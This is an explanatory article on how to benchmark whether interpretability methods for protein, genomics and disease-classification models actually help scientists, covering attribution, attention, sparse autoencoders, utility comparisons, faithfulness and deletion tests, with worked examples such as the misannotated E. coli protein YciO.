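# Measuring whether interpretability methods help scientists: benchmarks in protein function, genomics and disease classification

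## Interpretability methods and the scientific models they are applied to

Interpretability methods produce human-readable explanations of what a trained machine-learning model has learned, or of why it gave a certain output. Biologists and clinicians use them on models that predict what a protein does, how a stretch of DNA behaves or whether a patient has a disease. An explanation may be a map of the positions in a protein that raised the model's score, a named feature, or a simple rule. Explanations need to be tested separately from predictions, because a model can predict well even when its explanations do not help anyone.

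In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the model DeepECtransformer to YciO, an *Escherichia coli* protein whose function was unknown. The model uses the sequence of an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, to predict which reaction that enzyme speeds up. It labelled YciO an L-threonylcarbamoyladenylate synthase, an enzyme that cells need to chemically modify their transfer RNA, with a score of 0.9108 out of 1. A biologist who receives this label wants to know which parts of the protein it depends on and whether to spend a month testing it.

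Kim and colleagues offered an explanation based on attention scores, which are weights that the network computes for each position. The stretches of YciO with high scores matched a known signature of the synthase family. They also purified the protein, mixed it with the ingredients of the reaction and detected one of the expected products. The activity was higher than the published range for the same enzyme in another bacterium.

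de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, then went over the case by hand. The active site, the pocket where the reaction takes place, is indeed largely the same in YciO as in TsaC, the protein that does this job in *E. coli*. But YciO made the product at 0.14 nanomolar per minute, against 2.8 micromolar for TsaC at the same enzyme concentration and in similar conditions, which is about 20,000 times slower. In living cells YciO does not do TsaC's job at all. Its surface and its neighbouring genes suggest some role with ribosomal RNA instead, and the weak activity may be a leftover from an ancestor that the two proteins share. So the explanation marked a real pattern in the protein, and the label was still wrong for the cell.

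### What goes into the models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each of which biologists call a residue. Each of the twenty common amino acids has its own letter, so a protein can be written as a string of letters. A motif is a short pattern that recurs across many proteins or stretches of DNA and is often associated with a particular function. For example, the motif GXGXXG, where G is the amino acid glycine and X is any residue, helps many enzymes hold the phosphate part of a helper molecule. Gene expression is the amount of RNA that a cell makes from a gene. A liver cell and a nerve cell carry the same genes but differ in which ones they express.

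Annotation databases record what researchers know or assume about each protein. UniProtKB is the most widely used one for protein function. Many of its entries carry an Enzyme Commission (EC) number, a four-part code that runs from general to specific. The label for YciO was 2.7.7.87, where the first 2 stands for transferases, enzymes that move a chemical group from one molecule to another. de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite estimates that experiments support the annotations of anywhere from less than 0.5% to 15% of the proteins in UniProtKB. Software inferred most of the functions from similarity to other sequences, so a benchmark that checks agreement with the database is often checking agreement with an earlier computer prediction.

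Four types of model come up throughout this field.

Protein language models are neural networks that learn to estimate how probable a sequence of amino acids is, much as text models do with words. In doing so, they learn statistical patterns that researchers can use to predict protein structure or function. A current example is ESMC, which Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* describes as the latest of the ESM family. Its largest version has 6 billion parameters.

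DNA sequence models do similar work on the genome. Enformer predicts gene expression from DNA. Researchers adapt others, such as DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, to tasks like predicting where transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) attach to DNA.

Single-cell expression models take as input the expression of thousands of genes in one cell. Geneformer is the best-known example. Researchers use these models to predict the cell's type or state, or to study which genes regulate which.

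Disease classifiers take a scan, a tissue image or a table of blood measurements and return the probability of a disease. The type of input determines how much work it takes to interpret an explanation. Scientists can look up a highlighted gene in the literature. When an explanation highlights pixels instead, somebody must first translate them into features that a person can interpret, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*.

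### The main families of methods

Attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output: residue 57 added 0.3 to the enzyme score, say, and residue 58 added nothing. One way to get such scores is to ask how steeply the output f changes when input xᵢ changes, and to multiply that slope by the input itself. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025), in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, give the formula as

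attributionᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ

The slope at a single point can mislead, for example where the output has already levelled off near its maximum. A method called integrated gradients therefore adds up the slopes along a path from a neutral baseline x′ to the real input x:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(αx + (1 − α)x′)/∂xᵢ dα

The scores can depend heavily on the baseline the user chooses, and it is not obvious what a neutral protein would be. Other attribution methods don't use gradients. In silico mutagenesis changes each letter of the sequence in turn and reruns the model. SHAP estimates a feature's contribution across many combinations of the other features. LIME fits a simple model to the complex one around a single input. Chen and colleagues warn that these methods often disagree about the same prediction, and they advise using several.

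Attention maps come from transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. At each layer, several units called heads compute weights that set how much each position in the sequence draws on every other position. The Enformer study, for example, averaged these weights over all heads and layers to find candidate enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise a gene's expression. Hunklinger and Ferruz report that, in protein models studied by Vig and colleagues, attention in the deepest layers matched the pairs of residues that touch in the folded protein, while attention in most layers matched binding sites. They caution that even if the attention weights capture an interaction, the model may not use it to produce the output. For YciO, likewise, high attention on the family signature is fair evidence that the network detected the signature, but weaker evidence that the label depended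 on it.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to test whether a given property can be read from it. For example, a probe might use the activity at each residue to predict whether that residue sits inside a cell membrane. If its predictions are accurate, the activity contains that information. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, so a successful probe does not establish that the model relies on the property.

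With a probe the researcher must name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the other end and looks for properties that nobody has listed. At one of its layers ESMC represents each residue by 2,560 numbers, and single numbers of this kind tend to respond to several unrelated things at once. The SAE, a small two-layer network, rewrites the list x as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

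Here b is a constant offset, dᵢ is a direction (a fixed list of 2,560 numbers that represents feature i), and fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active at this residue. Training brings the sum close to x while keeping most fᵢ at zero. In the ESMC version, exactly 64 of the 16,384 features are active at each residue.

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, looked for the features that best separate the main classes of enzyme. For hydrolases, which use water to split molecules, the top feature's description refers to catalytic triad geometry, the arrangement of three residues that do the cutting in many of these enzymes. Two details weaken the evidence that the feature captures this mechanism. GPT-5, a general language model, wrote the descriptions, so each is a hypothesis about its feature. The feature's mutual information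 with enzyme class is also only 0.025; given the number of hydrolases in the benchmark, knowing the feature removes less than 5% of the uncertainty about whether a protein is a hydrolase.

The features work better in combination than individually. Hu and colleagues trained a linear probe on them that assigned 78.9% of 974 test proteins to the correct enzyme subclass out of 161. BLASTp, a standard search that finds the most similar known sequence and copies its label, reached 80.5%, although it found no match for about one protein in eight. Adding the strength of each feature raised the probe's accuracy to 85.6%. These figures measure prediction accuracy, not whether biologists gain anything from reading the features.

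SAEs also lose information, so explanations based on their features leave out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's internal activity with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features. The model's performance fell to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A counterfactual example is a slightly altered input that produces a very different output. For example, replacing one serine in the active site with alanine might lower the enzyme score from 0.9 to 0.1. For images, a generative model can draw the same scan with and without the trait that influences the classifier. Counterfactuals suit bench scientists, who can often make the altered protein and measure its activity. If the real mutant stays active, the model's prediction was wrong.

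Some models need no separate explanation because they are readable by design. Examples include linear models, small decision trees, and rules such as "classify as infected if marker A is above 10 and marker B is below 3". Chen and colleagues also include neural networks structured around known biology, such as P-NET, whose hidden units stand for genes and pathways. This stretches the word "readable" somewhat, and P-NET's developers still used attribution to find which units mattered. A readable rule also doesn't show whether the markers have anything to do with the cause of the disease.

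### Reading the numbers

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 proteins, of which 100 are truly enzymes. The counts are invented.

| | Truly an enzyme | Not an enzyme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts "enzyme" | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Model predicts "not an enzyme" | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of true enzymes that the model finds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is mostly what matters to a laboratory that pays for every test, while recall matters to a screening programme that must not miss a case. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.73. The model answers correctly 94% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because a model that always answered "not an enzyme" would be correct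 90% of the time.

F1 can be combined across many classes in two ways. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare enzyme counts as much as a common one, while micro-F1 pools the counts from all classes before computing F1. The two scores can differ widely. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, the older tool DeepEC had a micro-F1 of 0.75 and a macro-F1 of 0.48.

These measures all depend on the score threshold for answering "enzyme", but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The proteins in the table form 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so if the enzyme has the higher score in 81,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

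A confidence interval shows how far a figure might be off because the sample was small. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval for a recall of 80 out of 100 runs from about 71% to 87%, while the interval for 8 out of 10, also 80%, runs from about 49% to 94%. Studies with a handful of experts or a few laboratory tests have similarly wide intervals.

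### Three levels of evaluation

These statistics can measure a model, an explanation or a person who uses both. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) classifies evaluations of interpretability by who takes part and the task they do.

Application-grounded evaluation has experts do their real task, or a shortened version of it. For proteins like YciO, one could ask biologists to choose candidates for lab testing, give the explanations to only half of the biologists, and compare how many of each group's choices are correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations written by humans. Such studies are slow and experts' time is expensive, but they directly test whether the explanations serve their purpose.

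Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, using tasks simple enough for lay participants. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or identify the change to the input that would alter the output. This suits general questions, such as which explanation format people understand fastest. In the prediction task, the correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if that output is scientifically wrong, so a participant who predicted that the model would output "synthase" for YciO would get full marks.

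Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a proxy for the explanation's quality, such as how few features it uses, how far the model's output falls when the highlighted residues are deleted, or how well those residues overlap with an annotated site. The YciO explanation would have scored well on overlap with the family signature. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought computed scores were most appropriate when experiments with people had already validated the type of model, and possibly also when a method was immature or human experiments would be unethical.

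Most published evaluation in biology stays at this level, and much of it is less formal than a computed score. *Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) surveyed 3,575 genomics papers. Nearly half relied on visual inspection of the explanations, most of the others used indirect proxies, and 2.81% reported laboratory experiments.

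## Deciding what it means to help a scientist

Anyone who builds a benchmark for usefulness has to decide who will use the explanations, for what task, what that person would do without them, and how much time and money the work may take. Papers on new interpretability methods often leave these choices open and promise something broad, such as trust in the model.

An explanation that helps one user may be useless to another. A heat map on a chest scan might help a radiologist reject a wrong diagnosis even if a researcher can learn nothing about the disease from it. *Foundational values for foundation models* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, treats the researcher's use as a separate aim, called knowledge extraction. It argues that explanations are more likely to reflect the cause of a disease if they agree across patients who have it, and especially if they also agree across independent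 models. But shortcuts can also be consistent across patients and models. If a hospital scans most of its sick patients on one machine, every model trained on those scans may learn to recognise the machine.

A benchmark should measure a result as close as possible to what the user finally wants. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, give an example from particle physics. Physicists train classifiers to label jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, as accurately as they can. The labels are only a step towards estimating a physical quantity, and much of the extra accuracy doesn't carry over to the estimate.

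The cost of using interpretability depends on who does the interpreting. Sharkey and colleagues observe that most scientists cannot yet use interpretability for discovery because it requires a rare combination of skills in machine learning, interpretability and the science itself. A study that gives every biologist a full-time interpretability specialist therefore tests a much more expensive service than one in which biologists work alone with a software package.

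### Five uses and their outcome measures

A hospital statistician might use explanations to find a classifier's shortcuts before doctors rely on it. To test this, researchers can train some models on scans with a planted shortcut, such as a small mark on the images of sick patients, and other models on clean scans. They then measure the share of faulty models the statistician catches and the number of clean models the statistician wrongly flags. Without an interpretability method, the statistician could instead use a table of error rates by hospital and patient group. Planted shortcuts are usually cruder than real ones, so a good score on this test is a minimum requirement.

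A biologist choosing experiments has a fixed laboratory budget, so the natural measure of help is the number of effects confirmed within that budget. The measure also needs to account for novelty, because explanations that steer people towards well-known genes could produce many confirmations without teaching anyone anything new.

For a curator who fills gaps in a protein database, the outcome to measure is the number of correct new labels per hour, at an error rate fixed in advance. A label should count as correct based on experimental evidence, not existing database entries. The test set should include proteins like YciO, where the best answer is to withhold the obvious label. Without the interpretability method, the curator would use a similarity search such as BLASTp.

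Researchers who hope to replace a large model with a simple rule extracted from it should measure the rule's accuracy on data from other laboratories and how much computation it needs. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) describes an attempt with scGPT, a single-cell expression model comparable to Geneformer. The extracted algorithm is compact and represents how blood cells develop. It runs 34.5 times faster than a standard multilayer probe and has roughly a thousandth of the trainable parameters. The paper describes it as the first competitive algorithm, to its author's knowledge, extracted from a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) by studying the model's internal workings. Other groups still need to replicate the result. For a biologist choosing software, the algorithm's speed relative to a probe would also matter less than how it compares with specialised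 tools, or with a simple rule fitted directly to the same data.

The last use is deciding single cases, as when a doctor must choose a treatment using a scan and a model's output. The measure is whether the doctor's final decision is right, with errors weighted by the harm they do. Reporting the cases where the model was right separately from those where it was wrong helps, because an explanation that merely makes doctors agree with the model more often will improve their decisions when it is right and worsen them when it is wrong. The baseline is the model's prediction and confidence without the explanation, and trials with experts can directly compare decisions made with and without it.

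### Utility as a difference

All five measures can go into the same definition. The utility of an explanation is the result that people achieve with it, minus the result that the same people achieve without it, using the same model and the same budget:

utility = R(people, model, budget, explanation) − R(people, model, budget, no explanation)

Here R is the outcome measure for the chosen use. "The same people" usually means either two randomly assigned groups or one group that works under both conditions, on different cases.

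Much depends on the comparison, as an invented example shows. A team wants to find genes that control how liver cells store fat. It can switch off only 100 genes, one at a time, and check whether fat storage changes.

| How the team chooses its 100 genes | Confirmed genes |
|---|---|
| Biologists using the literature, no AI | 12 |
| Biologists with a model's ranked list | 24 |
| Biologists with the ranked list and explanations | 26 |
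| Standard statistical method: rank genes by how much their expression differs between fatty and healthy cells | 27 |

The team with explanations more than doubled its yield compared with no AI, and a press release could truthfully say so. It confirmed two more genes than with the ranked list alone, but with samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 10 fewer to 14 more, so the explanations may have had no effect. The team confirmed one gene fewer than with the statistical method, and it also had to run a large model.

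Only the comparison with the ranked list measures how useful the explanations are. The comparison with no AI also credits the explanations for the model's predictions. A benchmark should also report the comparison with the statistical method, because it addresses the more practical question of whether the laboratory needed the model at all.

The table also leaves out the cost of the explanations. Suppose the time biologists spent reading them cost as much as ten more experiments. Without explanations, the team could have tested 110 genes and, at the same success rate, confirmed about 26. That would remove the explanations' advantage, or nearly all of it if genes further down the list are less likely to be confirmed.

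*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used real data to examine whether attention in scGPT and Geneformer helps to predict the effects of disturbing a gene. Researchers had hoped to read the attention scores between pairs of genes as a map of which genes regulate which. These scores reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The attention patterns also reflected protein interactions in the early layers and gene regulation in the late ones.

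But trivial scores that describe each gene on its own reached 0.81 to 0.88, and adding the pair scores to them did not improve the predictions. The single-gene scores did better in both of the human cell lines Kendiukhov compared, K562 and RPE1. He could have reported a success if he had compared attention only with chance. When he switched off the attention heads associated with regulation, the predictions got no worse.

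Before looking at any explanation, the team should also write down what it might do differently as a result. Gambhir and colleagues call this an intervention plan. If no possible set of SHAP scores would change which genes the team tests or whether it keeps the model, the scores aren't useful for that job. A plan also protects against confirmation bias, because without one, people can take an expected explanation as proof that the model is sound and an unexpected one as a discovery.

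### Six levels of result

Most published results in this field are not differences of this kind, so a reader needs some way to rank them. Kendiukhov, who runs a research programme on interpreting biological models, distinguishes six levels:

1. Researchers can decode some biological property from the model.
2. A feature inside the model has a coherent biological interpretation.
3. The feature adds information beyond simple baselines and known confounders (other factors that could produce the same pattern).
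4. Changing the feature changes what the model computes.
5. The result carries over to other data, models or species, or becomes a tool that works without the model.
6. The result predicts an unknown biological fact, and the prediction survives an experiment chosen before anyone knew the outcome.

He places most of the difficult work between levels three and five. The attention scores in his study reached the lower levels and failed at the third. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports a similar pattern for SAE features in the same two models. Between 29% and 59% of the features matched known biological annotations, a level-two result. The features contained very little information about which gene regulates which, and the paper concludes that models will need training that accounts for perturbed cells to learn these relationships.

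Meeting a higher level doesn't guarantee meeting the lower ones. A feature can change the model's computation (level four) but fail level three because it gives a biologist no more information than a simple baseline. The list also has no level for utility. Even a confirmed prediction at level six might have come just as quickly from the model's ranked list, or from a good biologist with no model.

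Kendiukhov addresses this in a separate proposal, which is to fix the amount of computing, researcher time and laboratory money, and ask whether interpretability then produces better hypotheses than the alternatives. The alternatives he names are differential expression (the statistical method in the liver example), classical methods for inferring gene networks, attribution that treats the model as a black box, and ordinary biological screening. This is close to the definition of utility above, but it compares whole ways of working. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the test would need another group that uses the same model but sees only its predictions. It would also need enough confirmed results to detect a modest difference, which makes it expensive.

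### Understanding as the goal

Some scientists would object that confirmed genes and correct labels are the wrong things to count, because the purpose of science is to understand. Rowan and Doostan (2025) take this view for the physical sciences in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*. A model can predict a phenomenon very accurately without showing scientists why it happens.

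Rowan and Doostan write about equation discovery, in which software searches for a short formula that fits the data. All 16 earlier works they compared treated short formulas as interpretable, and only two also connected interpretability with the physical meaning of the terms. In response, they use an example often cited in this literature, Kepler's laws of planetary motion. The laws were short and accurate, but Kepler did not know why they held. Newton explained them about 70 years later by deriving them from his mechanics and the law of gravity.

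They therefore call a learned model interpretable when scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or when it supplies an empirical part of a model derived that way. The basic principles may differ between fields, and in biology the chemistry of an active site might have to serve as one, as conservation of energy does in physics. By this standard, even a readable rule about blood markers is uninterpretable until somebody connects the markers to the disease.

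Rowan and Doostan accept that, under this definition, a truly new principle cannot be interpretable, because nobody has anything to derive it from. They imagine software that recovers an equation for a substance spreading through a moving fluid. Three of its terms describe flow, diffusion and chemical reaction, and nobody recognises the fourth. The fourth term may be an error or the only discovery in the equation. They still see value in a short formula, because a later scientist has a better chance of deriving it. This is a serious problem for a benchmark that scores explanations by their agreement with known mechanisms, because it rewards rediscovery and may penalise anything new.

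Microscope AI is a more optimistic version of the same goal. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes it as training a model to predict some data, studying what the model learned, and letting people use that knowledge in their own decisions. It quotes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compared a neural network to a telescope. Looking through one teaches us something about the telescope, but much more remarkable things about the stars. Sharkey and colleagues say the approach is appealing because networks can handle very large and varied datasets, while traditional methods typically assume simple, linear relationships and struggle with such data.

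The telescope comparison assumes that whatever the network learned is true of the world. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) separates how a particular model works from what it can show about the system that produced its data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state that they want to explain the network and that its field of application is secondary. A complete and faithful account of a network that had learned to recognise one hospital's scanner would satisfy them, but a biologist would learn only about the scanner from it.

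Gambhir and colleagues hold that a real discovery requires both understanding the model's structure and connecting it to existing scientific knowledge. But they accept a network whose inner workings are obscure when it is a fast substitute for a calculation that physicists already trust, as long as somebody has checked where it is reliable. They credit machine learning with new insights into dark matter halos, but they answer "not yet" to whether explainable AI has explained anything novel in high-energy physics.

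Other machine-learning researchers think understanding is too vague a goal, and prefer to treat interpretability methods as diagnostic instruments. An X-ray can show a broken bone and a heart monitor can show an irregular beat, and doctors accept both as useful even though neither explains a patient's overall health. These researchers want evidence that a method works on a narrowly defined task, such as detecting whether an image classifier recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them. They also think users should try simpler tools first, including the model's own confidence. Evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model isn't enough to show that it helps with the task.

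A third position is that well-tested predictions are often enough. The philosopher Alex John London has argued this for medicine, where doctors were justified in prescribing aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had evidence that it worked. By the same reasoning, a diagnostic model that has done well in careful trials deserves more confidence than a less accurate one with a persuasive explanation. An example from biology is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Gambhir and colleagues call it extremely difficult to interpret, although they note that its design uses known links between a protein's evolution and its shape.

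Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to the word of an oracle, which people can believe only for outside reasons such as its past record. Someone who shares London's view can agree and reply that a clinical trial provides such a record. But a record covers only the conditions in which the model was tested. DeepECtransformer performed well across many enzymes, and that record did not show that its prediction for YciO was wrong.

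### What each side could accept as a measurement

People who regard interpretability methods as diagnostics and people who are satisfied with validated prediction can both accept the definition of utility above. The first group would measure how well a method does its stated job. The second would look at decisions about new patients or new experiments, and would consider explanations worthwhile only if those decisions improved.

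Understanding is harder to measure. A panel of experts could judge whether somebody has derived a result from accepted principles, but this is slow and gives no credit for partial progress. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a more practical criterion, which is that people understand a set of observations when they have a compact explanation from which they could reproduce the observations or predict further ones. Compactness alone isn't enough, since a zip file is compact but rarely helps anyone understand its contents.

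In 2024 Barman and colleagues proposed a benchmark for scientific understanding in people and machines that also judges by performance. It tests whether they can give relevant facts, use them to build an explanation, and work out what would happen if circumstances were different. Questions of the last kind suit interpretability well because an experiment can often check the answer. For example, researchers could give biologists the prediction for YciO, show half of them the attention map as well, and ask them all whether YciO could keep *E. coli* alive if the bacterium lost TsaC. The correct answer is no. The attention map highlighted the family signature, so it might well make the biologists' answers worse, in which case its utility would be negative.

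Questions of this kind are the most promising common ground if they cover conditions in which nobody has tested the model. People who value mechanism expect understanding to carry over to such conditions, and people who value prediction get an answer that is right or wrong. The two groups would still disagree about how long to wait before judging whether a method helped. A six-month study of Kepler's laws would have recorded excellent predictions but missed the support the laws gave Newton's theory 70 years later.

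## Separating the quality of an explanation from the accuracy of the model

An explanation can mislead a scientist because it misdescribes the model, or because it accurately describes a model that has learned the wrong thing. If an evaluation does not separate these two causes, the interpretability method's score will depend partly on how accurate the model is.

In an invented example, a hospital has two classifiers that detect a lung infection in chest scans, both with an AUROC of 0.90. The patch model relies on cloudy patches in the lungs, which the infection causes. The scanner model relies on a small mark that one of the hospital's machines prints in the corner of every image. Most of the sickest patients go to that machine, so the mark appears on 90% of the scans of infected patients and 10% of the others. With those percentages, a classifier that used only the mark would have an AUROC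 of 0.90.

### Faithful or biologically correct

An explanation of either model can be faithful or not, and biologically correct or not.

| | Biologically correct | Biologically incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | A map of the patch model highlights the cloudy patches | A map of the scanner model highlights the corner mark |
| **Unfaithful** | A map of the scanner model highlights the cloudy patches | A map of the scanner model highlights the edges of the ribs |

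The map that shows cloudy patches for the scanner model is probably the most dangerous of the four. It agrees with the textbooks, so a radiologist would find it convincing, and it would reassure the hospital about a model that will fail at another hospital. The map that highlights the corner mark describes the disease incorrectly, but it is close to ideal for a statistician looking for shortcuts.

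In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish errors in predictive accuracy, which arise when the model approximates the relationships in the data, from errors in descriptive accuracy, which arise later, when an interpretability method approximates what the model has learned. Descriptive accuracy is another name for faithfulness. Besides good average accuracy, Murdoch and colleagues want a model to have errors that aren't concentrated in one class and predictions that don't change much when it is trained on slightly less data. The scanner model could meet both conditions if every scan came from the same hospital.

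A good method can also look bad because the model is poor. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated small images in which they knew which pixels carried information about the class. They trained simple classifiers on the images and measured how well each method's importance scores separated the informative pixels from the rest. When the images contained no class information, the classifiers performed at chance and every method had an AUROC of about 0.5. When the signal was strong, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate and the best methods separated the pixels almost perfectly. If a benchmark tested one method on a weak protein model and another on a strong one, the difference in scores could therefore come from the models rather than the methods.

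### Keeping the model fixed

The simplest remedy is to apply several interpretability methods to the same trained model. The model's accuracy and shortcuts are then the same for every method, so any difference between the explanations comes from the methods or their settings.

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, tested explanation methods on two networks that classify photographs of barley grains. One network detected pink fusarium, a fungal infection, with 96.2% accuracy. The other detected skinned grains, which have lost part of their husk, with 95.8% accuracy. For each network, they compared 13 methods, plus an average of all the methods' maps, on 12 metrics. These covered faithfulness, simplicity, stability when the image is rotated or brightened, and agreement with areas marked by hand.

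The methods ranked differently on different metrics, even when both metrics were supposed to measure faithfulness. LIME and SHAP did best on a metric that removed whole segments of the image and recorded how far the network's output fell, probably because both methods also score whole segments. Methods that score single pixels did better on the metric that removed single pixels. Tětková and colleagues then combined all the metrics into one ranking for each type of damage, allowing for sampling error.

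| Method | Rank for pink fusarium (of 14) | Rank for skinned grains (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, "EpsilonPlusFlat" rules | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP | 3 | 5 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, "EpsilonGammaBox" rules | 6 | 13 |
| LIME | 7 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 8 |
| Occlusion | 13 | 3 |
| Plain gradients | 14 | 14 |

Occlusion, which covers a small window of the image and records the change in output, ranked near the top for one kind of damage and near the bottom for the other. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the inputs by working backwards through the layers. It ranked first on skinned grains with one set of rules and second to last with another. A claim that one method is better than another therefore needs to specify the model, the settings and the metric.

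Tětková and colleagues also scored the hand-drawn annotations as if they were explanations. On the single-pixel metric, where higher is better, the annotations scored 0.50 for skinned grains but only 0.18 for pink fusarium. The researchers suggest that infected grains often look unhealthy in other ways, so the network may use more than the pink areas. An expert's annotation is therefore a poor standard for judging whether an explanation is faithful to the network, even if it marks the disease correctly.

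Holding the model fixed doesn't show which of two conflicting maps is right. If one method highlights the corner for the scanner model and another highlights the lungs, the hospital learns only that the methods disagree, and radiologists asked to choose would probably pick the lungs. Agreement wouldn't show that the maps are right either. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's precision, meaning its stability, from its trueness, and a method can be wrong in the same way every time.

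With SAEs, researchers also need to judge the feature separately from its written description. The usual test gives a language model the description and asks it to predict where the feature will be active. A low score may mean that the feature is incoherent, or only that the description is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, leave out the description. They show a person five excerpts of text, four of which activate the feature, and ask for the odd one out. Across 56 features, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Biologists could try the same test on the ESMC features that GPT-5 described, using stretches of protein instead of text.

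### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers can test which map describes the model by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. *RISE* (2018) describes two such tests for images, and both also work on sequences. The deletion test removes parts of the input, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's score at each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score falls quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the parts in the same order, so the score should rise quickly.

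Suppose a model scores a stretch of five residues: serine, histidine, aspartate, alanine and leucine. The score starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.40 if the serine is present, 0.30 if the histidine is present and 0.10 if the aspartate is present. The alanine and leucine don't affect it. Map A ranks the residues in the order listed, and map B ranks them in reverse.

| Residues masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
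|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score, map B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The area under the resulting curve summarises each row. Every step covers a fifth of the sequence, so by the trapezoidal rule

area = 0.2 × (½s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + ½s₅)

where s₀ to s₅ are the six scores. This gives 0.28 for map A and 0.72 for map B, and a low area is better. Papers usually call it the AUC, but it is not an AUROC. It is roughly the model's average score while the tester deletes the sequence.

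On the insertion test, where a higher area is better, map A gets 0.72 and map B gets 0.28. The two tests mirror each other here because each residue contributes separately. In a real network they can give conflicting results. If a protein contains two copies of a motif and one is enough for the full score, deleting the first copy changes nothing, while inserting it alone restores the full score.

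A larger problem is that the model may never have trained on anything like a protein with three residues blanked out, so its score may fall because the input is strange and not because an important residue is missing. *Poly-CAM* (2022) warns that both tests tend to create such inputs, and uses blurred images as a partial remedy. *FRInGe* (2026) still uses blurring, replacing each pixel with an average over a window about a tenth as wide as the image. Blurring keeps the colours natural, but it can leave traces of the feature it was supposed to remove.

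Sequences can't be blurred like images, so a tester has to hide parts of them by replacing letters. Zhou and colleagues audited models that predict where transcription factors bind, and masked DNA with N, the letter for an unknown base. A tester could also swap in random letters, or letters from related sequences, and report whether the ranking of interpretability methods stays the same.

Methods that resemble the deletion and insertion tests also have an advantage on them. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) presents a method that builds its maps by perturbing the input, and this method outscored all its rivals on insertion. The paper describes this result as expected, because the metric perturbs the input in a similar way.

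For the scanner model, deletion and insertion tests would favor the corner map over the other map, because blurring the corner would make the model's score drop sharply, while blurring the lungs would barely change it. But a map of the cloudy patches would do just as well on the patch model. The tests can therefore distinguish the top row of the first table from the bottom row, but not the left column from the right.

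### Random explanations and random networks

A deletion area of 0.45 is hard to interpret without the area for a random ranking, which averages 0.50 in the toy sequence. The random ranking shows what an explanation with no information would score, so a method that does not beat it has failed. Because this control is easy to beat, a better one for images is an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines sharp changes in brightness without using the model.

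A harder test keeps the explanation method unchanged and breaks the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained image network with random values, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps after each replacement. In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so a map that depends on what a network has learned about the real classes should differ from the map for a network trained on the correct labels.

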